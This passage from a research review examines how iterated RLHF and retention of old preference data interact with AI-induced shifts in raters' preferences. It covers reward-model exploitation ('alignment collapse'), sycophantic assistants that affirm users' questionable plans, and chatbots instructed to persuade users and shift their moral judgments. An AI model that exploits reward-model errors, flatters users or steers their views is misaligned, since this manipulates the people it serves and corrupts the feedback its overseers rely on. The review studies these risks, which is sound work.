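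Mixing in past snapshots also doesn't change the set of stable points where the process can settle, as Khorsandi and colleagues show. At a stable point, the model has stopped changing, so every snapshot in the window is the same and averaging them makes no difference. The coin therefore settles at 75% whether the developer trains on the last batch or the last twenty.

That argument works for a rolling window, which eventually drops the data from before the process settled, but not for an anchor. If the developer reserves 20% of the training weight for data from the original 70% coin, those data stay in the mixture and never come to match the rest. The prediction then settles at 73.8% instead of 75%, and the amplification falls from 1.25 to 1.19. The reduction is small because this coin responds weakly, but no amount of old post-deployment data could change the end point at all.

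All of these results assume, as Perdomo and colleagues' framework does, that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption fits raters badly because people remember past interactions. Users who have never seen flattery will judge the same assistant differently from users who have had years of it.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the framework in 2022 to populations whose next state depends on their current state as well as on the model. As Khorsandi and colleagues describe it, retraining still converges there if the next state isn't too sensitive to these two influences. The earlier model with lasting shifts is at the edge of what such a theorem could cover. If people start a round one unit further along, latest-only training moves the assistant one unit further too, and people end the round exactly one unit further along. Because this gap doesn't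 shrink, a constant overshoot can push people on indefinitely. If even a little of the shift fades each round, the gap shrinks, which is why the version with fading had a limit.

### Models that learn from their own output

Other theorems concern successive models, each trained on text or images generated by its predecessors. Researchers call the resulting decline in output quality model collapse. The studies compare two policies, replacing the old data each round and keeping all of it, which correspond to discarding and keeping old preference data.

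Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on short stories for young children. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals. When new data replaced old, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation, and one eighth-generation model wrote the nonsense phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell.

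Accumulation also gives later models more data, so in one version of the experiment the replacement dataset grew to the same size. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the old data matters in itself. Models that generate molecular structures gave similar results. With images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

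Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data from the one before. If data are replaced each round, the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times the first-round error. If data accumulate, it is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

times the first-round error, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. In the $i$th round, the new data make up only $1/i$ of the pool, so their noise enters at $1/i$ of its full size, and squaring gives $1/i^2$.

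This looks like a strong case for keeping old preference data, yet in the earlier model, keeping all of it at equal weight let the shift grow without limit. The results differ because the errors are of different kinds. Noise points in a different direction each round, so much of it cancels, while an overshoot points the same way every time. If we replace the noise in the same formula with a constant push, its contributions are $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit.

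| Rounds | Noise, old data replaced | Noise, old data kept | Constant push, old data replaced | Constant push, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 100 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 1,000 | 7.49 |

The noise columns give the expected squared error and the push columns give the distance moved, both relative to the first round. Keeping old data greatly reduces both, but it bounds only the error from noise.

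### The supply of fresh real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues add no new real data after the first round, but Turgeman and Tirer (2026) allow some in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. Their model estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model, nobody can tell which are which, and all the data accumulate.

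They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the expected share of the round's new batch that is real, $n_t$ is the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole pool after adding it. Each term is the expected share of the pool that is fresh real data from that round. The estimate converges if these shares add up to infinity, and otherwise some error remains forever.

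With batches of equal size, any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. The share can even shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough, as $1/\ln t$ does and $1/\sqrt{t}$ doesn't. With no fresh real data, the original data keep the expected squared error of the estimated average from exceeding twice its starting value, but the error never falls below that starting value.

"Enough" means an infinite number of rounds, and the error can shrink very slowly. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the average shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about $10^{15}$ times as much if 99% is. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations for the 90% case, the error rises by a quarter before it begins to fall.

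They also trained an image generator in repeated rounds on a standard set of small photographs. Its quality rose above its starting level whenever the batches included new photographs, but never when the batches contained only its own images. But when most of each batch was synthetic, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theorem doesn't predict.

These theorems assume that the true distribution is fixed, so they are hard to apply to raters, whose preferences may shift. Under that assumption, a real sample from round 50 is as useful as one from round 1, and more human data is always better because only the model's outputs are contaminated.

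In the suspected loop, the assistant changes the preferences of the people whose judgments train it, so a batch from round 50 may come entirely from real people and still carry the full AI-induced shift. A developer who followed Turgeman and Tirer's criterion by gathering plenty of fresh human judgments would get the ones the assistant had affected most. The closest equivalent to their fresh real data would be new judgments from people who don't use assistants, who may become harder to find.

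The analogy also assumes there is no overshoot. Turgeman and Tirer's model generates samples centred on its current estimate, so it never pushes that estimate in a particular direction. In both theorems, success means returning to the original distribution. This makes sense for photographs and for judgments about whether an answer's arithmetic is right, but less so for a preference that people have changed for good reasons, because the original distribution is then out of date.

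### Beliefs that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* has a theorem about a different danger, which is that people and an AI system can become so confident in what they have told each other that new evidence no longer changes their beliefs. The paper also looks for signs of a feedback loop in chat logs.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models one AI system and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same fixed quantity, such as the cost of keeping an old car running for another year. At each step, every user makes a noisy measurement and combines it with their earlier measurements and the AI system's latest estimate. The AI system then combines the users' estimates. More certain estimates get more weight.

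Two numbers describe how far the participants trust each other. The AI system multiplies each user's stated certainty by $\lambda_1$, and each user multiplies the AI system's by $\lambda_2$. A trust level of 1 means taking the other's certainty at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. The group locks in a false belief, with probability 1, if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Suppose there are 100 users and both trust levels are 0.2, so the product of these three numbers is 4. Each user starts with one unit of certainty, measured as precision (one divided by the variance), which adds up across independent pieces of evidence. The AI system counts 0.2 units from each user, or 20 in total. Each user then counts a fifth of those 20 units and gains 4, although nobody has measured anything new. A second round trip turns those 4 units into 16.

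If both trust levels are 0.05, the AI system counts 5 units and each user gets back 0.25, so the echo fades and the group converges on the truth.

The cause is double counting. The users treat the AI system's answer as independent evidence, but it already contains their own earlier beliefs. When they report back, the AI system counts those beliefs again. Above the threshold, the certainty from double counting multiplies with each round, while certainty from real measurements grows only steadily. Soon a new measurement has almost no weight, and the group's beliefs stay roughly where the first few measurements happened to put them. In the paper's simulations, groups with a product of 0.9 approached the truth, and all 15 groups with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value.

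"False" here means only that the group's combined beliefs do not converge to the exact truth. (The theorem is worded in terms of each person's private average, which does approach the truth, but its proof is about the combined beliefs.) In the example with 100 users, the first measurements already average out much of the noise, and a rough calculation puts the typical final error at less than a tenth of a single measurement's typical error. The main harm is that the group can no longer correct itself, which would matter far more if the early evidence was biased or the world later changed.

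The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. With a million users, trust levels slightly over 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. But *The Lock-in Hypothesis* notes that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and the same might be true of training. If the AI system averaged its users' certainty instead of adding it up, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the condition would reduce to $\lambda_2 > 1$, which means that users trust the AI system's stated certainty more than their own. An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between people and to change slowly over time.

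Applied to preferences, the theorem describes people whose preferences stop changing, whereas a ratchet would keep shifting them. The word "false" also loses its meaning, because there is no true value for how much praise someone should want. Double counting could still happen if raters took an assistant's brisk style as a sign of what good answers look like, and a developer then treated their judgments as independent evidence that brisk answers are good.

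The paper doesn't compare retention policies, but its example suggests how they would differ. Reports from a few rounds ago already contain the echo, so mixing them in would delay the growth without lowering the return of four units for one. Pre-deployment reports contain no echo. Guaranteeing them a share $a$ of the AI system's trust would lower the return to $4(1-a)$, so preventing lock-in would require a share above 75%. A smaller share wouldn't be enough, as can also happen in the log-odds version of the earlier model.

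### Reward models that learn from the assistant they train

The last result concerns the reward model, and it doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. A reward model learns from judgments on the assistant's answers, so the assistant influences what its own future scorer will know. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what an assistant would maximize if training took this influence into account:

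$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \rangle$$

The first term is the reward model's current score for answer $y$ to request $x$. The second, the steering term, measures the answer's effect on later scores. $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would change if this answer had slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would raise the scores of the assistant's answers overall. The brackets measure how closely the two align.

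Suppose the reward model overrates long answers. When the assistant writes one, raters mark it down, and the retrained reward model gives similar answers lower scores. This makes the steering term negative, which cancels some of the undeserved reward.

Standard training leaves this term out. The assistant moves toward whatever the reward model currently overrates, and by the time new judgments have corrected that error, the assistant has found another. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*, in which the assistant exploits gaps in what the reward model has learned and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce the errors.

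They tested a correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the model stood in for human raters. Standard training used only the reward model's score. Two other versions added an estimate of the steering term to that score. One computed the estimate from the stand-in rater's actual preferences, and the other from how the reward model's scores had changed since its previous update.

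A separate language model then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to invite false answers. The version with access to the rater's preferences beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The other version won on 242, lost on 201 and tied on 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties.

This is modest evidence. The more successful version relies on information a developer wouldn't have, and some of its wins came from declining to answer. The less successful one led only narrowly, in a single training run. The test also didn't compare any of these models with the starting model, so it shows that the correction helped, but not that standard training had made the model worse.

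A smaller simulation bears more directly on discarding. The researchers ran standard training for 4,000 rounds with a simple reward model and varied how many past samples it kept. Keeping the latest 1, 50 or 500 samples did not reliably prevent collapse. Keeping the entire history let the assistant get close to the best possible result, and so did giving the reward model a much larger network. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the reward model's size and memory, which may help explain why *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that exploitation diminished from round to round. The mathematics is less secure than the simulation because the derivation assumes a loss that curves upward in every direction, and the loss of the researchers' small network did not meet that condition at any of the 81 points they checked.

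Old data help in this simulation because the simulated preferences never change. A correction from round 10 is still valid in round 4,000, and a reward model that no longer reflects it can repeat the mistake. If raters' preferences changed, keeping the full history would still prevent corrections from being lost, but some of the labels would reflect preferences people no longer held.

The more practical of the two corrections could also backfire if preferences change. It gives an answer a bonus when the answer's score rises between updates, on the assumption that the reward model had underrated it. If the score rose because the assistant had taught raters to like flattery, flattering answers would get the bonus. The correction would then add to the overshoot in the direction people were already drifting.

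## Training experiments that keep, discount or drop old data

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi kept preferences fixed while retraining an assistant over several rounds, and found that pooling every batch of judgments worked best. Son and colleagues changed preferences on a schedule, and found that giving old judgments full weight made the model much worse at predicting current preferences. This difference in setup explains why the results seem to support opposite advice for developers. The trained model could not influence the preferences it learned from in either experiment.

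### Discounting when preferences drift on their own

The best technical case for discounting is NS-DPO, or non-stationary DPO, from Son and colleagues. It applies the age discount described earlier to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma(h_i), \qquad h_i = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i|x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_i'|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'|x_i)}\right]$$

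Here $x_i$ is a request, $a_i$ is the answer the rater chose and $a_i'$ is the one they rejected. $h_i$ is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores, multiplied by a constant $\tau$, and $\sigma$ turns $h_i$ into a Bradley–Terry probability. If the discount $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. At 0.95, the value used in most of the language-model tests, a judgment loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

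The researchers needed preferences that changed in a known way, so they created the drift themselves. In each language-model test, they spread judgments over 100 time steps and measured how well the trained model predicted preferences at step 101. In one test, a public reward model called PairRM labelled the earlier pairs of answers and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. The researchers varied when the switch happened and the proportion of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed.

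If preferences switch at step 81, only a fifth of the labels reflect the new preferences. Those labels get a fifth of the weight in ordinary DPO, but about 65% with a discount of 0.95. When the reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% throughout and was up to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's.

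Gradual drift gave similar results. In a dataset of survey questions about global issues, Son and colleagues gradually shifted the opinions from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian. NS-DPO scored above 60%, against around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt barely helped. When the labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points. It also matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't drift.

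A smaller synthetic test compared NS-DPO's discounting with a sliding window, which drops everything before a cutoff. A window that covered only the final stable period eventually did as well as NS-DPO but took more training steps. Longer windows included conflicting judgments and did worse. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its discount than the sliding window was to its length, with accuracy above 80% for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97.

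The discount still has to come from somewhere. For the tests that switched suddenly from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated it from the date of the switch, which gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer wouldn't know that date. Their theorem about NS-DPO has a similar requirement. It bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best one for current preferences, and it uses the discount

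$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where $B$ is a cap on how far preferences move over $T$ steps and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which they can move. More movement calls for a heavier discount. The theorem treats $B$ as a known constant, but in the suspected loop it would depend on the discount, because the discount affects the assistant and the assistant affects how far people move.

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the labels before training and trained each model once, so no model could affect the preferences it learned. They mention that the discount could centre on a date other than the present, giving less weight to judgments made before or after it. If that date came before deployment, the method would favour pre-deployment data.

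### Keeping everything when the rater never changes

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four full rounds of retraining. In each round, an assistant with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between the answers in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main tests, on these choices and used it to score the assistant during training.

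The researchers trained this small reward model on the latest batch alone, on all batches together, or on a sample drawn from every batch but no larger than one batch. As training moved the assistant further from its starting point, they tracked the score it received from the 7-billion-parameter model.

Using all the batches gave the best results, most clearly when the assistant had moved a moderate distance. The researchers plot this lead as curves but don't give a single number for it. Even training on the latest batch alone was much better than stopping after one round. After one round, the assistant's ratings turned negative once it had moved far enough, because it exploited errors in the small reward model. After four rounds, ratings stayed positive under all three policies.

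Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the amount of data, since earlier research had found that reward models trained on more judgments are harder to exploit. By round four, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest batch. The sampled set is a better test of whether old judgments help in themselves, because it included them without being any larger. It did only slightly better than the latest batch. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more judgments, and a developer who could afford to collect four times as many new ones might get much of it without keeping any old data. (In the story-writing experiments from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, by contrast, keeping old data helped even when the datasets were the same size.)

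Keeping old reward models worked less well than keeping old judgments. When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores from every round's reward model did no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging did almost as well by the fourth round as pooling the data.

These comparisons restarted the assistant from the same base model each round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's assistant, it failed to recover from early exploitation, and its average rating never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. This happened even though its reward model still learned from a sample of all the batches. Keeping old judgments may therefore do little to undo a problem the assistant has already learned if the developer continues training from the same parameters.

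The stand-in rater applied exactly the same standard throughout, so the answers compared in round one could become out of date, but the preferences expressed could not. The researchers point out that the theory of performative prediction applies to their set-up because each reward model affects the data for the next one. However, the reward model affects that data only by changing which answers the assistant writes, not how the rater judges them.

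### Forgetting only what has changed

An age discount reduces the weight of every old judgment, including those that are still accurate. Someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still cares whether they are true. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a way to forget only the preferences that have changed.

Their system chooses which of several existing answers to show a user, and learns from the user's rating of that answer. For each answer $k$, it predicts a rating $\hat r_k$ and estimates its own uncertainty $\sigma_k$, which falls as it sees more ratings of similar answers from similar users. It then shows the answer with the highest value of

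$$\hat r_k + c\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k$$

where $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of its recent prediction errors for that user and $c$ is a constant. If it has been predicting a user's ratings well, it mostly shows the answer it expects them to like best. If it has been predicting badly, it tries answers it is less sure about.

In standard systems of this kind, uncertainty only shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the system can stay confident about a preference the user no longer has. PEARL adds uncertainty back whenever a prediction is worse than the user's running average:

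$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

The matrix $A^{-1}$ represents the system's uncertainty about each combination of features, $g$ describes the user and the answer just shown, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. A larger error adds more uncertainty, but only about features like those in $g$. If a user's taste in length changes but their taste in formality doesn't, the system should become less certain about length but not about formality. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that when only 5 of 128 feature directions change, a uniform discount has to add about 25 times as much total uncertainty to achieve the same effect.

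They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After some initial training, they inverted the ratings of a fraction of the users, so each of these users' favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they inverted the ratings of half the users.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
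| PEARL without adding uncertainty back | 0.616 |
| Mild uniform discount (0.999 per step) | 0.614 |
| Always show the answer with the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Stronger uniform discount (0.99 per step) | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updates after the initial training | 0.541 |

When preferences were stable, PEARL scored 0.681 and always showing the highest prediction scored 0.684, so selective forgetting lowered the score very little. When three quarters of users changed, a model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than random choice at 0.537. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on old data when preferences really have reversed.

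PEARL's forgetting changes how confident the system is, not which ratings it trains on, so the result is weaker evidence about retention than it first appears. After the initial training, every method that kept learning updated on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings. The scores in the table also come after ten passes through the same recorded interactions. After one pass, PEARL did not significantly outperform always showing the item with the highest predicted rating. The inversion reversed all of a user's ratings, so the experiment tested what happens when some users' preferences change completely, but not when only some of a user's preferences change.

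When preferences changed gradually over the first three passes, adding uncertainty back raised the score by only 0.2 points out of 100, compared with 2.5 in the table. This test is more relevant to the suspected loop because an AI-induced shift would probably be gradual too. If regular retraining kept up with the shift, the predictions might never be wrong enough to trigger much forgetting.

### Why the results don't conflict

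Pooling judgments from several rounds reduces noise, but it also includes older preferences. Suppose a developer collects 100 judgments a round to estimate what percentage of raters currently prefer the careful answer about the car. If opinion is close to evenly split and isn't changing, an estimate from the latest round is typically off by 5 percentage points, and one from the last four rounds by 2.5.

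Now suppose the true percentage moves by $v$ points each round. The four batches are 1.5 rounds old on average, so the pooled estimate lags by $1.5v$. Pooling has the lower expected squared error only if

$$2.5^2 + (1.5v)^2 < 5^2$$

This holds when preferences move by less than about 2.9 points a round. With 1,000 judgments a round, the threshold falls to about 0.9 because the latest batch alone is quite precise. Pooling worked better for Wolf and colleagues, who set $v$ to zero, while discounting worked better for Son and colleagues, who made preferences move a long way. A developer could reasonably pool data on factual accuracy and discount data on tone.

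Like the three studies, this calculation scores each policy by how closely it matches what raters prefer *now*, which is a poor test of the suspected loop. In the earlier model with lasting shifts, latest-only training would get a perfect score while shifting people's preferences more than any other policy. An anchor would reduce the shift but score worse because its data lag behind. To measure amplification, researchers would have to compare people's preferences under different retention policies, in a setting where those policies can affect the preferences.

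### The missing experiment

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to both let a model influence its simulated raters and vary the weight given to the raters' earlier judgments, though several include parts of this design.

Wei and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of dropping old data. In each round of their main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, simulated users selected 5,000, and the generator trained on a mixture of selected pictures and real photographs. The photographs covered ten classes equally, but the users began with a strong preference for one. When users preferred airplanes and the mixture contained no photographs, airplanes rose from about 10% of the generator's output to more than 95% by round 20. With 90% photographs, all ten classes stayed about equally common, whether the users began by preferring airplanes or cats.

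The researchers also tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. With 50% photographs, these classes each made up roughly 6–8%, and with 80%, roughly 10–11%. A mixture with only 33% photographs also met the target when the researchers chose photographs that favoured these classes. Which data is kept can therefore matter as much as the amount.

However, the photographs preserved variety in the output. They did not represent the users' earlier judgments or preserve their original taste for airplanes. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the generator's average output each round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. By that rule, the users' preference for airplanes would fall from 1 to about 0.84 with 90% photographs. It would fall less with none, since the generator would be producing more of what they already liked. The photographs would thus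 have prevented the collapse in variety while increasing the shift in preferences. The collapse came mainly from repeated selection, which can happen even if users' preferences never change.

Their theorem also doesn't explain why the 90% mixture was stable. Its guarantee uses worst-case constants, and for users this selective, it would apply only if the selected pictures made up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Even for users who choose almost at random, the photographs would have to make up more than 83% of the data.

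In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let an assistant influence stand-ins for people more directly. The stand-ins were language models, each fine-tuned on texts from one of nine centuries to represent people of that time. In one test, the assistant learned from a stand-in's judgments. The researchers then fine-tuned the stand-in on the assistant's outputs while also moving it toward the next century's values.

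Qiu and colleagues compared assistants trained on the latest judgments with assistants trained on a forecast of future ones. To continue a straight-line trend, the forecast adds the latest change to the latest judgments. This gives earlier judgments negative weight, which is almost the opposite of how an anchor uses them. On a measure of how close the stand-ins came to the values of later centuries, DPO training scored 38.96 with a forecast of this kind and 36.65 with the latest judgments. With RLHF, forecasting damaged the models' ability to follow instructions so badly that they couldn't complete the test. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They did not test pooling or an anchor, and scores on their measure rise with movement toward later values, whatever caused it.

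*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly updates a model on feedback from a simulated user. The simulated user is a language model with fixed parameters, so the rater does not change between updates.

Researchers could build the missing experiment from these parts. They would run the retraining loop from Wolf and colleagues and, after each round, fine-tune the stand-in rater slightly on the assistant's answers. They would then compare training on the first batch only, the latest batch only, all the batches, and a mixture with a 20% anchor. They would measure the AI-induced shift against an identical rater never exposed to the assistant's answers.

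Four rounds would probably be too few to detect a difference between training methods. In the earlier model with lasting shifts, people's preferences shift by 0.40 after four rounds of training on only the latest data and by 0.34 when the training data never change. Random variation between runs could easily hide that difference. After twenty rounds, the shifts are 2.0 and 0.88. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor for four rounds, so twenty rounds would take about a week at the same rate.

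The experiment would show whether training on only the latest data amplifies a shift when the overshoot results from actual training rather than being assumed. But the researchers would still choose how strongly to fine-tune the stand-in on the assistant's answers, and so how easily the stand-in's preferences change. Only experiments on people can measure how far an assistant moves their preferences and how long the change lasts.

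## Experiments on whether AI assistants change what people prefer

The suspected loop can run outside a simulation only if an assistant shifts people's preferences, the shift lasts until they next judge answers, and it changes which answers they favour. Many experiments have tested for shifts, but few have measured how long they last, and fewer still have measured how people's ratings of AI answers change.

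### Shifts during and soon after use

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking about feelings with a chatbot makes people more likely to choose one again. They ran three studies with a total of 1,951 participants. The first was a survey. In the other two, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

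After the five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The chatbot may account for little of this gap of almost 25 points. According to the researchers' counts, about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the human group had preferred a chatbot at the start. Preference for a chatbot therefore rose by about 2 points in the chatbot group and fell by about 17 in the human group. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. The AI-induced shift is close to 25 points if people would otherwise have talked to a supportive stranger, but perhaps only 2 if they would have talked to nobody.

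People's opinions of the chatbot did improve, and they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected to. The effect size (d), which is the difference divided by the typical spread in the data, was 0.91. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about a personal issue and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

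| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Across all participants, both changes were small (d = 0.12). Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences moved toward AI and away from humans only when conversations turned personal. After adjustment for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. But the open-ended group moved toward AI almost as much as the personal group, even though only about 10% of its conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43%. Either a little personal conversation is enough to shift preferences, or other everyday uses have a similar effect.

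The exact numbers may be unreliable for two reasons. The personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, which is a lot for randomly assigned groups. The analysis also left out more than 60% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they had missed daily tasks or surveys.

Retraining mostly changes how an assistant behaves, so comparisons between styles of assistant are especially useful for judging the loop. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared three styles over three weeks with 1,364 US adults. A sycophantic version of GPT-4o affirmed users' views, a neutral version avoided taking sides, and a challenging version questioned their reasoning. Participants in these three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving a questionable plan, such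 as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. A fourth group had no conversations.

Each week, participants in the three AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. The sycophantic group still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people.

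An assistant's style may also change what people ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 95,000 prompts from 1,015 participants in a longitudinal study. People who used sycophantic or biased models more often asked the AI to judge or decide something for them. Raters often write the prompts whose answers they judge, so a change in what they ask could change the preference data even if their taste in answers stayed the same.

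### Opinions and values

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some of them with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, those who used the biased assistant expressed attitudes closer to the side it favoured. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

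*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen even when people reject suggestions they disagree with. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from a one-sided selection supplied by an opinionated assistant. The evidence for this explanation is not strictly causal.

Reading an AI summary can shift people's views even if they write nothing themselves. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants looked at mock search results with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the view it presented. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

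All these assistants and summaries leaned toward one side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested assistants that were supposed to have no position. In a preregistered study (one whose plan is filed in advance), 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

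Right after the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. Compared with the reading group, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. All three models moved people in much the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out in pooled preference data.

### What remains later

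The shift that Rahman and colleagues found mostly disappeared within one task. When participants turned to the next dilemma, without AI, their differences from the reading group had shrunk to near zero. With only about 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. Its 53 participants rated the immorality of eight situations, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of these with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and had neutral conversations with another chatbot for the other four. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the initial rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Forty-seven participants returned 14–16 days later.

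| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shift seems to have lasted in full over the two weeks without growing. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing, but ratings also fell slightly after the neutral conversations, and subtracting that change leaves a shift of 0.47 points at both times. They contrast the shift's persistence with conformity to other people's views, which they say typically fades within about three days.

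The design makes it hard to tell how much of the shift was due to persuasion. An unusually high rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, so ordinary fluctuation would look like persuasion. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the direction of argument at random for each situation would have separated persuasion from fluctuation more clearly.

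The two studies may also disagree because their designs differed. Teng and colleagues deliberately tried to persuade participants and then asked about the same situations again, so participants could remember the arguments or their own previous answers. Rahman and colleagues used assistants with no persuasive aim and gave people a new dilemma each time. This is closer to what raters do, since they usually judge new answers to new requests. Even in Teng and colleagues' study, whether an effect lasted depended on the question. The overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared after two weeks.

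In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At the end, users of the warm versions were more interested in future AI companionship than users of the cold ones, by 5.8 points out of 100.

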